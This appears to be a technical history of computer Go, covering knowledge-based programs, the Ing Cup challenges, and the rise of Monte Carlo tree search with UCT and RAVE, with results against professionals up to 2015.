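A program of this kind divides the board into local problems, solves each separately and adds up the answers. This works only if the problems don't affect one another. Bouzy and Cazenave acknowledged that this assumption of independence was false, but considered it necessary because programs could complete only local searches, not global ones.

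A program that searches each part of the board separately and combines the results may misjudge a position by dozens of points, even when each search is correct. Suppose a black group has two areas that could each become an eye, and separate searches show that Black can answer any white move within either area and keep that eye. The program would count the group as alive. But if one white move threatens both eyes, Black can save only one of them, and the whole group dies.

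Müller killed a group in a similar way in the 29-stone game against Many Faces. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* (Müller, 2001) describes a combination that exploited a hidden dependency between two eye areas that had seemed safe. He had already reduced another group to a single eye, and the program had wasted moves trying to rescue it. Müller wrote that most of the program's moves were reasonable and that it made just enough mistakes to lose by six points.

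He thought its main problem was its overall plan, because it fought a stronger player on equal terms when it could have protected its enormous lead with slow, safe moves. Yet Fotland's 1993 description already included rules for playing safe when ahead. If the 1998 version still had them, they evidently did not prevent these losses, perhaps because a program does not defend groups it rates as safe. A more cautious style might not have been enough, since HandTalk had lost to a professional at a similarly large handicap a few weeks earlier.

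Errors could also spread through the evaluation. When Bouzy's program Indigo judged a group dead, it reassigned the stones to the opponent, merged them with the surrounding enemy groups and evaluated the board again. The merged group was larger and looked safer, which could change the program's judgement of neighbouring groups. This procedure was right when the first judgement was correct, but otherwise the later judgements were based on a mistake.

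Programs could excel at one local problem and gain little from it in real games. Thomas Wolf's GoTools solved life-and-death problems at 5 dan level and once found an error in a published dictionary of them, but it could handle only completely enclosed groups with at most thirteen empty points. Groups in real games usually have gaps in their surroundings and neighbouring groups that may help them survive. Bouzy and Cazenave regarded the inability to judge such groups as the major obstacle in computer Go.

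Programmers naturally responded to a lost game by adding a rule for the position that had gone wrong. Improving a program this way became harder as it grew, because each new rule generated more moves that the evaluation function had to compare with the old ones. If the function overrates a bad new move by 20 points, the program will play that move instead of a good one. A rule can therefore be right in every position its author had in mind and still make the program weaker. Fotland tried to limit this risk by having his rules generate only reasonable moves, so that evaluation errors had fewer chances to produce a terrible one. But a program can't play a good move that none of its rules generates.

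Weights caused similar trouble. Bouzy and Cazenave warned that a program that overvalues connections may connect all its groups before doing anything else. Programs like Go Intellect combine values from many move generators, so raising one generator's values also changes how often the others' moves are chosen. Bouzy and Helmstetter wrote that a hand-made move generator always contains errors and remains incomplete, and that knowledge-based programs were very difficult to improve.

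Collecting knowledge automatically was much less useful than Fotland had hoped. He had Many Faces go through professional games, and whenever it had not considered the professional's move, it saved the surrounding 8×8 area as a new pattern. Many of these moves belonged to fights that extended beyond the pattern, or depended on deep reading that the shape of the stones did not reveal.

The size of these programs also led to ordinary programming errors. In the deciding game of the 1999 Ing Cup, Goemate retreated for no apparent reason at move 131, which Müller attributed to a bug. It lost more than ten points over the next few moves and lost the game by 13 points.

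### The Ing challenges

The Ing Cup provides the most regular series of games between these programs and people. The Ing Foundation, a Taiwan-based organization that promoted Go, matched the winner of each year's computer tournament against three young players, who gave it a large handicap. The program had to win two of the three games to collect a prize. Once a program had won a prize at one handicap, the next prize required a win at a smaller one. Fotland's website, Smart Games, describes typical opponents as amateur 5 or 6 dans about twelve years old.

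Nick Wedd's list on computer-go.info gives the following results. Published handicaps sometimes differ by one because the foundation described a 17-stone handicap as "16 moves", meaning that Black places 16 stones and then makes the first ordinary move.

| Year | Program | Opponents | Stones | Program's wins and losses | Prize won (Taiwanese dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Goliath | One 6 dan, aged 16 | 17 | 0–1 | – |
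| 1991 | Goliath | Three young 5 dans | 17 | 3–0 | 100,000 |
| 1991 | Goliath | Three young 5 dans | 15 | 0–3 | – |
| 1993 | HandTalk | Three 3 dans, aged 12 | 15 | 1–2 | – |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | Three top youth players | 15 | 0–3 | – |
| 1995 | HandTalk | Youth champions, aged 9 and 10 | 15 | 2–1 | 150,000 |
| 1995 | HandTalk | Youth champions, aged 9 and 10 | 13 | 2–1 | 200,000 |
| 1996 | HandTalk | Three young players | 11 | 0–3 | – |
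| 1997 | HandTalk | Three inseis | 11 | 2–1 | 250,000 |
| 1998 | Many Faces of Go | Three inseis | 9 | 0–3 | – |
| 1999 | Go4++ | Three inseis | 9 | 0–3 | – |
| 2000 | Wulu | Three inseis | 9 | 0–3 | – |

The next prize, 400,000 Taiwanese dollars for winning at nine stones, was still unclaimed when the series ended. The top prize, also unclaimed, was 40 million Taiwanese dollars (over a million US dollars) for beating a leading professional in a best-of-seven match without a handicap. Wedd dates the last Ing tournament to 2000, while Smart Games and the British Go Association date it to 2001. Wedd's date seems right, since Fotland's own results table lists the 2001 tournament under a different sponsor, the Intelligent Go Foundation.

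The programs clearly improved between 1991 and 1997. If n stones are worth n − ½ ranks, Goliath's results put it at about 10 to 13 kyu, compared with HandTalk's 5 or 6 kyu six years later. The steps in between are hard to measure because the opponents varied. HandTalk lost to 3 dans at 15 stones in 1993 and beat young champions at 13 stones two years later, but part of that change may be due to playing children. The children's ranks are also uncertain. At the 1998 event HandTalk beat a ten-year-old 3 dan without a handicap, according to computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup*. At 150 Elo points a rank, a 6 kyu program should win such a game about once in a thousand. Either the girl played far below her usual level or she was weaker than a European 3 dan.

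The nine straight losses from 1998 to 2000 could have happened even if programs had stayed equally strong or improved somewhat. Suppose that the later programs were exactly as strong as HandTalk in 1997 and that 11 stones had been the right handicap. At nine stones they would have been two ranks too weak and won about 7% to 15% of their games, depending on how many Elo points a rank is worth. They would then have lost nine in a row between 23% and 54% of the time.

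The strongest program also did not always win the tournament, because luck had a large effect over only five to seven rounds. Many Faces, for example, won the Ing Cup in 1998 but came fourth in that year's FOST Cup in Tokyo and eighth in the 2000 Ing Cup.

The few public games after that do not settle the question. Many Faces beat a Korean insei in 2001 and a nervous 13-year-old of about 6 dan in 2005, but each time it had a 15-stone handicap, larger than HandTalk had needed in 1997. These wins show that Many Faces was no weaker than about 10 kyu, but not whether it had become stronger than HandTalk. According to the British Go Association's history, programs were still improving in 2006, though more slowly than before.

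### Why faster processors did little

Wedd writes on computer-go.info that processor power was doubling every two years, but that this had little effect on the performance of Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. The British Go Association agrees, and blames algorithms that scaled badly if at all. Neither cites a test, such as games between copies of one program on fast and slow machines, but the description of Many Faces makes the claim plausible.

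With ideal alpha-beta pruning, a chess program with 35 legal moves a turn does about six times as much work for each further turn it searches, so three doublings of computer speed, an eightfold increase, let it search slightly more than one turn deeper. With 200 legal moves, as in Go, each further turn multiplies the work by about 14, and the same increase in speed adds about three quarters of a turn. This disadvantage is too small to explain why chess programs kept gaining from faster hardware and Go programs hardly did.

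The unreliable evaluation function accounts for more of the difference, because a deeper search only applied the same faulty judgement of groups to later positions. Much of that judgement also didn't depend on speed. A processor eight times as fast found the same patterns sooner, but any rule that miscounted a group's eyes still miscounted them.

Local searches did benefit, since a program with more time could read a capture more deeply. According to Bouzy and Cazenave, the benefit was limited because a local search often runs out of nearby moves while the fight is still undecided, as the outcome depends on stones further away. The program then has to accept an uncertain answer, which it combines with others on the false assumption that they are independent. Extra time fixes neither problem. Bouzy and Cazenave did expect some gain for programs that grouped stones by their overall shape. That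 method is accurate only in quiet positions, and a faster computer could reach such positions more often.

HandTalk dominated the tournaments of the mid-1990s while searching very little, which also suggests that search did not separate the best programs from the rest. Chen Zhixing believed that many other things mattered more. Bouzy and Cazenave argued in 2001 that even with much greater computing power, a brute-force search of the whole board would be inefficient, because it would spend most of its time on plainly bad moves. They thought it more promising to split the game into separate local searches, which had already worked in the endgame, but expected this to be difficult in the middle game.

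## How Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move

Monte Carlo programs evaluate a position by playing many fast games, called playouts, from that position to the end with random or nearly random moves, and averaging the results. They therefore don't have to judge whether groups in unfinished positions are alive or dead, which knowledge-based programs often got wrong.

### Averaging random games

Brügmann's *Monte Carlo Go* (1993) describes Gobble, the first Go program based on playouts. Apart from the rules, its only Go knowledge was a ban on filling its own eyes. Without the ban, no group could stay alive and the random games would never end.

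Gobble valued each point on the board by averaging the results of all the playouts in which a player was the first to move there, at any stage of the game. After every playout it sorted the moves by value, and the next playout followed the new order with a few random swaps. The swaps became rarer as the search went on, an idea Brügmann took from simulated annealing, a minimisation method that imitates the slow cooling of a metal. After 10,000 playouts from an empty 9×9 board, using only the rules of Go, Gobble valued the points near the centre at about 5 points to Black and those on the edge at between 0.9 and 3.4, correctly rating the edge as a poor place to start.

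Brügmann estimated Gobble's strength at about 25 kyu on 9×9, based on twenty games against a version of The Many Faces of Go that Fotland rated at 16 kyu. Gobble used only 500 to 1,000 playouts per move in its basic form and needed a three-stone handicap to have a chance of winning.

Ten years later, Bouzy and Helmstetter tested which parts of this design mattered in *Developments on Monte Carlo Go*. Their simplest program uses plain Monte Carlo evaluation, which plays a fixed number of completely random playouts after each legal move and picks the move with the highest average score. Simulated annealing did not significantly improve it. Gobble's method of crediting every move in a playout, not just the first, cut the time for a 9×9 game from over two hours to five minutes but made the program about 14 points a game worse.

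The Monte Carlo programs Olga and Oleg were about as strong as Bouzy's knowledge-based Indigo on 9×9 but lost to GNU Go 3.2 by more than 30 points a game. On the full 19×19 board, Oleg lost seven games to GNU Go by an average of 83 points, although it ran 50,000 playouts a move and took about three hours a game.

More playouts could not have closed that gap, because they make the averages more precise but the averages estimate the wrong quantity. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of playouts. The scores of single playouts had a standard deviation of about 45 points for much of the game, so the average of 10,000 playouts is typically off by about 0.45 points. Oleg with 10,000 playouts a move beat Oleg with 1,000 by 12.7 points a game, but increasing the number from 10,000 to 100,000 gained only another 3.2 points.

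### Taking good replies into account

Plain Monte Carlo evaluation measures how well a move does against an opponent who answers at random. Suppose Black can threaten a white group and only one of White's 50 replies saves it. Black wins 10% of playouts after that reply and 90% after any other. The threat averages 88%, so it looks much better than a solid move that wins 60% of the time whatever White does. Against a competent opponent, who would find the saving reply, the threat is a terrible move. Running more playouts only makes the 88% estimate more precise. Gobble made many pointless threats of this kind.

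The obvious remedy is to evaluate each reply separately and assume that the opponent will choose the best one. When Bouzy and Helmstetter tried this, both programs lost to their one-move versions, by 2.1 and 2.4 points a game. One of their explanations was that the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. If eleven moves are equally good and their estimated values have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will on average be 1.58 too high, because it is the one with the largest upward error. This bias disappears only when one move is better than the rest by about four standard deviations.

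Coulom measured the effect in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006), using 1,500 positions from games that Crazy Stone had played against itself. He compared the estimate at each stage of a search with a better one based on twice as many playouts. After 128 playouts, the value of the best-looking move was 37 points too high on average. The average over all playouts was 3.3 points too low, because it included playouts in which one side had chosen a bad move. After 262,144 playouts, the best-looking move's value was 0.25 points too high and the average over all playouts was 0.58 points too low. A program should therefore rely on the average when it has few playouts and on the best move's value when it has many. Monte Carlo tree search shifts from one to the other gradually, and separately for each position it examines.

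### The four steps

The search keeps a tree in memory that at first contains only the current position. It then repeats the following steps, usually thousands of times, until its time runs out:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree, mostly choosing those that have done well for the player to move.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
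3. **Playout.** From there it plays a fast game to the end.
4. **Backup.** It adds the result to the statistics of every position that it passed through on the way down.

In the example above, White's saving reply soon has the best record for White, so the search selects it more and more often. The average for Black's threat falls from 88% towards 10%, and the search shifts to the solid move. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the best average or, in many versions, the one with the most playouts, since a high average from a few playouts may be luck.

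During selection, Crazy Stone chose each move with a probability that roughly matched its chance of being better than the current favourite. Bouzy had earlier sped up Monte Carlo programs by permanently discarding moves that looked bad. Coulom considered this dangerous in a tree, because a move may look bad until the search finds its strong follow-up. Crazy Stone therefore kept every move's probability above zero. For the backup step, it used a formula that shifted from the average towards the value of the most-searched move as playouts accumulated.

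Coulom tested Crazy Stone in 100-game matches on 9×9, on a computer that ran about 17,000 playouts a second from the empty board. It won 61% against the 2005 version of Indigo, which by then also used Monte Carlo search, while using less time. Against GNU Go 3.6 it won 25% with 4 minutes a game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16. Coulom describes his error margins of 4 to 5 percentage points as 95% confidence intervals, but for 100 games they equal one standard error. The true intervals are about twice as wide, so these matches alone don't establish that Crazy Stone improved with more time, though later tests of MoGo make it likely.

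Crazy Stone's losses to GNU Go came mostly from ladders and long capturing races, and its wins came from better judgement of the whole board. Knowledge-based programs, by contrast, often searched local positions correctly but combined the results into a wrong evaluation of the whole board.

### UCB1 and UCT

Selection has to divide a limited number of playouts between moves that look good and moves the search has hardly tried. Coulom estimated in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that measuring a move's win rate to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 playouts. Measuring 200 legal moves this precisely would take two million playouts to look one move ahead, and most of them would go to hopeless moves.

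Statisticians know this as the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates and wants to win as much as possible over many plays. Playing only the machine with the best record risks missing a better one that started badly, while testing all of them equally wastes money. A rule called UCB1 ("upper confidence bound") tells the gambler to play the machine with the highest value of

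win rate + c √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the gambler has played that machine, N is the total number of plays on all machines, and c sets how strongly the rule favours exploration. The original version has c = √2. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as a machine gets more plays and grows slowly while the others are getting them, so the rule never abandons a machine for good.

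Suppose c = 1 and a position has two possible moves. Move A has won 60 of 100 playouts and move B has won 5 of 10, so N is 110 and ln N is about 4.70.

- A scores 0.60 + √(4.70 / 100) ≈ 0.82.
- B scores 0.50 + √(4.70 / 10) ≈ 1.19.

The program tries B next, despite its lower win rate, because ten playouts are too few to estimate that rate reliably. If B keeps winning half its playouts, the program will try it about 38 more times before A has the higher score again.

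In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, Kocsis and Szepesvári treated every position in the tree as a separate bandit problem, with the legal moves as the machines. They named the method UCT, for "UCB applied to trees". On the opponent's turns, the rule uses win rates from the opponent's point of view. UCT backs up plain averages instead of using Crazy Stone's special formula. The best move gets an ever larger share of the playouts, so the average over all moves approaches the value of the best one.

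Gelly, Wang and colleagues introduced MoGo, the first Go program to use UCT, in *Modification of UCT with Patterns in Monte-Carlo Go* (2006). MoGo scored a playout as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, while Crazy Stone had used the margin in points. MoGo's developers found the simpler measure much more robust. With this scoring, a safe half-point win also counts for more than a gamble on winning by fifty points.

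In *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, Wang and Gelly varied the strength of MoGo's exploration bonus in 9×9 games against GNU Go 3.6, using random playouts. They used a refined form of UCB1 that also accounts for how much a move's results vary. At 5% of the standard bonus, MoGo won 3% of its games, because it stuck with whichever moves looked good first. It won 36% to 42% with 80% to 120% of the standard bonus, and only 20% with six times the standard. The bonus therefore doesn't need fine tuning, but MoGo wins far fewer games at extreme values.

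### What convergence promises

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's chance of choosing a wrong move tends to zero as the number of playouts grows. Plain Monte Carlo evaluation has no such guarantee, since it can keep ranking a threat highest even when the opponent can refute it, no matter how many playouts are run.

"Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning" compared UCT with plain Monte Carlo search on artificial games in which every move has a random value, hidden from the players, and the total at the end decides who wins. The game trees were small enough to solve exactly, with a choice of either two moves at each of twenty turns or eight moves at each of eight turns. The error rate of plain Monte Carlo search levelled off well above zero. UCT's error rate kept falling and reached zero after about as many evaluations as alpha-beta needed. If a small error rate was acceptable, UCT could be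 faster than alpha-beta.

The theorem doesn't establish that any practical number of playouts is enough. Its proof limits the chance of error after t playouts to C / tᵃ, where C is a constant and a = (ρ/2)(Δ/36)². Here Δ is the gap in win rate between the best move and the next best, and ρ is an unspecified positive constant. If ρ is 1 and the gap is 0.1, a is about 0.000004. Halving the limit would then require multiplying the number of playouts by a number with about 78,000 digits. UCT does far better than this in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

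The artificial games give a more realistic idea of how many playouts UCT needs. With b moves a turn and d turns, it needed roughly b^(d/2) playouts to stop making errors. For 200 moves a turn and only 20 turns, that is about 10²³ playouts, which would take some 200 billion years at Crazy Stone's speed on 9×9. On the full board, Monte Carlo programs have to choose their moves long before they have run enough playouts for the guarantee to be useful.

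The quality of those early choices depends on whether the playouts favor roughly the right moves. They may not when the outcome depends on one long sequence of forced moves, as in a ladder. Random playouts almost never follow such a sequence correctly, so the program evaluates the position correctly only once the tree contains most of the sequence. Until then, the search may explore other moves instead, because the crucial sequence looks unpromising.

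UCB1 may not be the ideal rule for a game either. It limits the gambler's losses during play, but a losing playout only takes up a Go program's time, and only the move it finally chooses counts. Coulom made this point in 2006 and added that deeper in the tree, the aim is instead to estimate each position's value accurately. Domshlak and Feldman later argued in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for programs that pick one move at a time. But these objections concern efficiency, and changes to the playouts made a much larger difference to MoGo than adjustments to its selection rule.

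### Better playouts

MoGo's first version played nearly random playouts, with some preference for captures, and most of the moves made no sense. Wang and Gelly replaced them with a short list of rules:

- If the opponent's last move left some stones with a single liberty, try to save them.
- Otherwise, look at the eight points around the last move, and play one where the surrounding 3×3 area matches a handwritten pattern, such as a cut between two enemy stones.
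- Otherwise, capture something if possible.
- Otherwise, play at random.

In 9×9 games against GNU Go 3.6, with 70,000 playouts a move, this raised MoGo's win rate from 41% to 80%. The gain came mainly from answering the last move. The playouts became less accurate when the program looked for the same patterns all over the board. The program learns something about a fight from a cut followed by a sensible answer, but it learns little about two opposite corners from one good move in each.

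GNU Go later offered a Monte Carlo mode with a similar scheme. According to the GNU Project's manual, this mode looks up each move's probability in a table, based on the 3×3 area around the move, any captures, and the distance from the previous move. One of the built-in tables imitates early MoGo.

Stronger moves in the playouts do not always make the search stronger. In *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, Gelly and Silver (2007) had a program learn to judge moves by playing against itself. When it played its preferred moves with little randomness, it won over 90% of games against MoGo's handwritten playout rules. They then used a partly randomised version of it for the playouts inside UCT. With these playouts, UCT won 9% of games against GNU Go 3.7.10 at its lowest level, no better than with purely random playouts, while with MoGo's rules it won 49%. Every version ran 5,000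 playouts a move, so speed can't explain the difference.

Gelly and Silver suggested that each playout policy has its own bias. If a policy attacks well but defends badly, for example, its playouts will make threatened groups look dead. MoGo's rules were weak, but their errors evidently favoured neither side much. Because of these biases, playouts are hard to improve by reasoning, so developers had to test each change in complete games.

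### RAVE and learned values

UCT learns slowly in positions with many legal moves, because each playout gives information about only one of them. After 300 playouts from a position with 300 legal moves, UCT may have tried each move just once.

Gelly and Silver's remedy, rapid action value estimation (RAVE), reuses a technique from Gobble. If a playout passes through a position and Black later plays on a given point, RAVE counts the result towards the value of playing there immediately. Bouzy and Helmstetter had noted that each player is the first to occupy a given point in about half of all playouts, so those 300 playouts provide about 150 results for each move.

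These results are less reliable, since a move that captures ten stones now may be useless forty moves later. RAVE therefore relies on them only at first. The value of a move is

β × (RAVE average) + (1 − β) × (ordinary average), with β = √(k / (3n + k))

where each average includes its own exploration bonus, n is the number of playouts through the position, and k is a constant. With k = 1,000, the RAVE average has full weight at the start, half after 1,000 playouts, and 18% after 10,000. MoGo did best with k at 1,000 or more, so the rapid estimates were worth roughly as much as several thousand ordinary playouts.

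Gelly and Silver also found a use in the search tree for the learned values that had failed in the playouts. When the search added a new position, each move started with its learned value, which counted as much as the results of 50 playouts. Results from actual playouts then gradually replaced it.

The improvements were added one at a time and tested in 9×9 games against GNU Go 3.7.10 at level 8, with 3,000 playouts per move. The last column uses the Elo formula to convert the win rates to rating differences.

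| Version of MoGo | Win rate | Elo gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| UCT with random playouts | 1.8% | – |
| + handwritten playout rules | 23.9% | 490 |
| + RAVE | 60.5% | 275 |
| + learned starting values | 69% | 65 |

Most of these figures come from several thousand games, so the order is secure. The size of each gain is less general, because every version faced the same opponent and 3,000 playouts is a small number that favours methods that learn quickly. In Wang and Gelly's test with 70,000 playouts, the handwritten rules were worth about 300 points, though that test used a different version of GNU Go.

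### Larger boards

Coulom wrote in 2006 that searching a tree for the whole 19×19 board did not seem reasonable. A full-size board has over four times as many points as 9×9, its playouts take longer, and each one gives a noisier estimate of any particular move's value. Gelly and Silver therefore expected better playouts, RAVE and starting values to matter more on larger boards, but they tested them only on 9×9.

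Wang and Gelly ran a controlled test on 13×13 with 70,000 playouts a move. They limited the tree to moves in and around groups of nearby stones, though playouts could still go anywhere on the board. The limit left fewer than 50 candidate moves a turn in the opening and let the search look seven or eight moves ahead on large boards. The win rate against GNU Go 3.6 at level 8 rose from 27% to 56%.

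MoGo also changed the rule that the program must try every move in a position once before repeating any. Deep in the tree, most positions receive too few playouts to try every move. MoGo instead gave untried moves a fixed score, so that it could return to a move that kept winning before trying the rest. It won 45% of games on a 9×9 board with the best setting for this score and 37.5% with a higher one, a difference that could be due to chance.

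Coulom generated Crazy Stone's patterns automatically. His talk *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go* describes a library of about 30,000 local shapes, some marking good moves and some bad ones. The program used them to guide playouts and to cut branches from the tree. Fotland had also collected patterns automatically for Many Faces, with little success. Imperfect patterns could be more useful in Crazy Stone because the playouts tested the moves they suggested. But a pattern could still do harm if it removed a good move from the tree.

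### More processors and more time

Brügmann pointed out in 1993 that random games suit parallel computers because each one is a simple, separate task. Building a tree is harder to divide among processors, because every playout should take account of the results before it. If several processors start at once with the same statistics, UCB1 sends them all down the same path.

MoGo's processors shared one tree in memory and took turns updating it. For the same total number of playouts, Wang and Gelly found no significant loss of strength from running four processors instead of one. For the same amount of time, four processors gained about 100 Elo points on CGOS. Separate machines can't share memory like this, and Wang and Gelly left the problem of clusters open. Programs can instead build a separate tree on each machine and combine the statistics for the first move, but the machines then repeat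 much of the same search.

The early papers contain enough results to estimate how much doubling the computation improved play on 9×9. The estimates in the first three rows come from win rates against GNU Go, converted with the Elo formula.

| Program | Increase in computation | Result | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 4 to 16 minutes a game | 25% to 36% | 45 |
| MoGo with random playouts | 5 to 60 seconds a move | 26% to 51.5% | 54 |
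| MoGo with RAVE and handwritten starting values | 3,000 to 70,000 playouts a move | 69% to 92% | 63 |
| MoGo | 1 to 4 processors | +100 Elo on CGOS | 50 |

Each figure is rough, and Crazy Stone's could easily be half or double the value shown, but four separate tests gave similar results. Unlike the knowledge-based programs, these programs grew stronger on faster hardware, but better methods added far more strength in a short time. MoGo's playout rules and RAVE together added about 765 points at 3,000 playouts a move, as much as thirteen or fourteen doublings at the average of about 55 points each.

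## Strength of Monte Carlo programs from 2006 to 2015

Crazy Stone won the 9×9 tournament at the 2006 Computer Olympiad but came only fifth on the full board. In December 2007 it won the first UEC Cup, a Japanese full-board tournament, and from 2008 all the leading programs used Monte Carlo methods. Their full-board strength, as measured by both KGS ranks and handicap games against professionals, rose steeply until early 2012 and much more slowly after that.

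### Ranks on KGS

GNU Go had peaked at 5 kyu on KGS. Its successors ranked as follows.

| Date | Program | Hardware | KGS rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2008 | MoGo | 64 four-core machines | Between 1 kyu and 1 dan |
| 2011 | Pachi | One PC, 8 threads | 1 dan |
| 2011 | Pachi | 64 machines, 22 threads each | 3 dan |
| 2011 | Zen | 26 cores | 5 dan |
| January 2012 | Crazy Stone | Not recorded | 5 dan |
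| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Not recorded | 6 dan |

The first row comes from a message by Olivier Teytaud, one of MoGo's developers, that Wegner quoted in *Parallel algorithms* (2008). The ranks for Pachi, an open-source program, come from *PACHI* (2012), by its developers, Baudiš and Gailly.

Zen was nine ranks above GNU Go's peak and about four and a half ranks above MoGo's level of three years earlier, while running on far fewer cores than MoGo. Grace, whose data end in 2013, found that Zen had gained close to one dan a year since it joined the server in 2009. However, Zen earned its 5 dan rank at 15 seconds a move and might have ranked differently in slow games.

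### Handicaps against professionals

The next table tracks the smallest handicap with which a program had beaten an 8-dan or 9-dan professional, based on the games on computer-go.info.

| Date | Stones | Program | Opponent | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | 9 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan 8p | 3,200 |
| February 2009 | 7 | MoGo | Chou Chun-Hsun 9p | 640 |
| December 2011 | 6 | Zen | Tei Meiko 9p | Not recorded |
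| March 2012 | 5, then 4 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki 9p | 22 |

The six-stone record may be a few months older. Programs won two of eight six-stone games at an event in June 2011, but the list omits their opponents.

The handicaps agree well with the KGS ranks. In Nick Wedd's conversion, 8p equals 8⅔ dan and nine stones are worth 8½ ranks, so MoGo's nine-stone win over Kim puts it at about 1 kyu. Zen's four-stone win over Takemiya puts it at 5½ dan. That is a gain of 5⅓ ranks in 3.6 years, or about 1.5 a year.

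A list of first wins can overstate the programs' usual strength. MoGo's seven-stone win against Chou in 2009 was its only win in four games against him that week. From September 2008 to July 2010, Chou played ten seven-stone games against various programs and won nine. By the Elo formula, a program that wins one game in ten is about 380 points short of even, so a fair handicap against him would have been nearly nine stones. Much of the improvement therefore probably came between the middle of 2010 and early 2012. In June 2012, Chou gave Zen four stones and lost.

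Programs showed a similar improvement against a lower-ranked professional, Aoba Kaori (4p). In 2008 she lost to Crazy Stone after giving it eight stones, and lost again after giving it seven. In November 2009 she gave Zen six stones and won, though the audience had expected Zen to win until it lost a ko near the end. A year later she lost to Zen at the same handicap.

The programs improved by several stones on ordinary hardware, so more powerful computers do not explain this progress. MoGo needed a supercomputer to beat Kim, but Crazy Stone used only eight cores in its two wins over Aoba, and Zen used 22 in its wins over Takemiya.

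### Slower progress or a plateau

The handicap record did not improve from March 2012 until March 2016, when a program first beat a 9-dan professional with three stones. Programs beat 9-dan professionals with four stones in each year from 2012 to 2015. Some accounts describe a three-stone win in June 2013 as a win over a top professional, but computer-go.info lists the opponent, Takuto Ooomote, only with a 9-dan rank from Tygem, an online server whose ranks are not comparable with professional ones.

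A plateau, strictly speaking, is a period with almost no yearly gain in strength. Programs may instead have kept improving, but more slowly. Whole-stone handicaps and whole-number ranks are too coarse to distinguish a plateau from slower improvement over a year or two, because a program can gain most of a stone before either changes.

From 2012 to 2015, computer-go.info records eight four-stone games between programs and 9-dan professionals in which it is clear who played whom:

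| Year | Opponent | Programs that won | Programs that lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Takemiya Masaki | Zen | – |
| 2012 | Chou Chun-Hsun | Zen | – |
| 2013 | Ishida Yoshio | Crazy Stone | Zen |
| 2014 | Yoda Norimoto | Crazy Stone | Zen |
| 2015 | Cho Chikun | DolBaram | – |
| 2015 | Chou Chun-Hsun | – | Zen |

The programs won three of the first four games and two of the last four. If four stones had made an even game in early 2012 and programs had then gained one stone a year, with each stone worth 230 Elo points, they would have won about 93% of four-stone games in 2014 and 98% in 2015. Their chance of losing two or more of the last four would have been about 1%. With a gain of a third of a stone a year, that chance would have been about 25%. The games are therefore strong evidence against the earlier pace of one stone a year, but they don't show whether progress slowed or stopped.

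Eight games are a small sample, and the margins were narrow. According to Martin Müller's blog, *Martin's Computer Go Adventures* (2015), Crazy Stone was more than ten points ahead of Yoda in their 2014 game, then wasted moves on needless defence and won by about three. Zen was also slightly ahead in its game that year before it made mistakes in the endgame, he wrote. All three losses in the table were Zen's, so they may reflect Zen more than programs in general. But other programs also lost in harder tests. Crazy Stone lost to Cho with a three-stone handicap in 2015, and in November that year DolBaram lost to Lian Xiao, a 7p, with four stones and then with five before winning with six.

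Franz-Josef Dickhut's matches were played as even games, so they avoid the uncertainty about handicaps. He beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015, and his European rating hardly changed between them (2,537 and 2,547). The identical scores are weaker evidence about the programs' progress than the handicap games, because a stronger program could also have lost 3–1. If the programs' true chance of winning each game was 25% in 2014, a gain of one stone would have raised it to about 56% in 2015, and Dickhut would still have won 3–0 or 3–1 nearly a quarter of the time. In its other even games against strong amateurs that year, Zen won two of three against the 6 dan Wen-Chih Chen, lost one to another 6 dan, and lost both its games to Rita Pocsai, a 5 dan.

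The main evidence that progress continued is Crazy Stone's rise from 5 to 6 dan on KGS in 26 months, or about 0.46 ranks a year. Each rank covers a range of strengths, so the true gain could have been from almost nothing to almost two ranks, but even two ranks would be only 0.9 ranks a year. Zen's three-stone win over Kobayashi Koichi in March 2016 also implies some progress, about one stone in four years. By then, however, programmers had begun experimenting with neural networks, so the older methods may not account for all of that progress.

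Progress slowed after early 2012, but the evidence does not show that it stopped. Together, the results fit a gain of a quarter to half a stone a year after that point, compared with about one and a half stones a year before. Part of the slowdown comes from measuring in stones, because a rank near 6 dan is worth more Elo points than one near 1 kyu, but progress also slowed in Elo. With the European values for each rank, the programs gained about 280 points a year from 2008 to 2012, and Crazy Stone gained about 100 a year from 2012 to 2014.

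### Fights that playouts misjudge

The slowdown occurred partly because playouts produced wrong results for certain fights. In a capturing race, if Black's group has two more liberties than White's, Black wins even when White moves first, so a competent player plays elsewhere. In a random playout, Black may waste several moves and lose the race. Averaging many playouts therefore makes Black's group appear to be in danger when it is safe.

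Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested MoGo on two such positions that they considered easy even for beginners. In one, Black had to play in the race at once, while in the other Black had already won it and needed to play elsewhere. They also gave MoGo a separate solver for the race and tried two ways of using it. The first added imaginary wins to the moves the solver recommended. The second discarded and replayed playouts whose result contradicted the solver. The table gives the share of runs in which each version chose a good move.

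| Version | Race still open, 1,000 playouts | Race already won, 1,000 playouts | Race already won, 30,000 playouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MoGo | 32% | 100% | 58% |
| Imaginary wins | 79% | 95% | 51% |
| Discarded playouts | 24% | 93% | 0% |
| Both | 84% | 93% | 54% |

When a capturing race was already won, every version of MoGo played worse with thirty times as many playouts, often spending a move on the race even though it could not lose. Adding a solver that identified the winner did not fix this. A playout in which Black wins the race after two unnecessary moves still matches the solver's result, although those moves would hurt Black in a real game. No version with a solver that Bourki and colleagues tried won more than half its games against standard MoGo.

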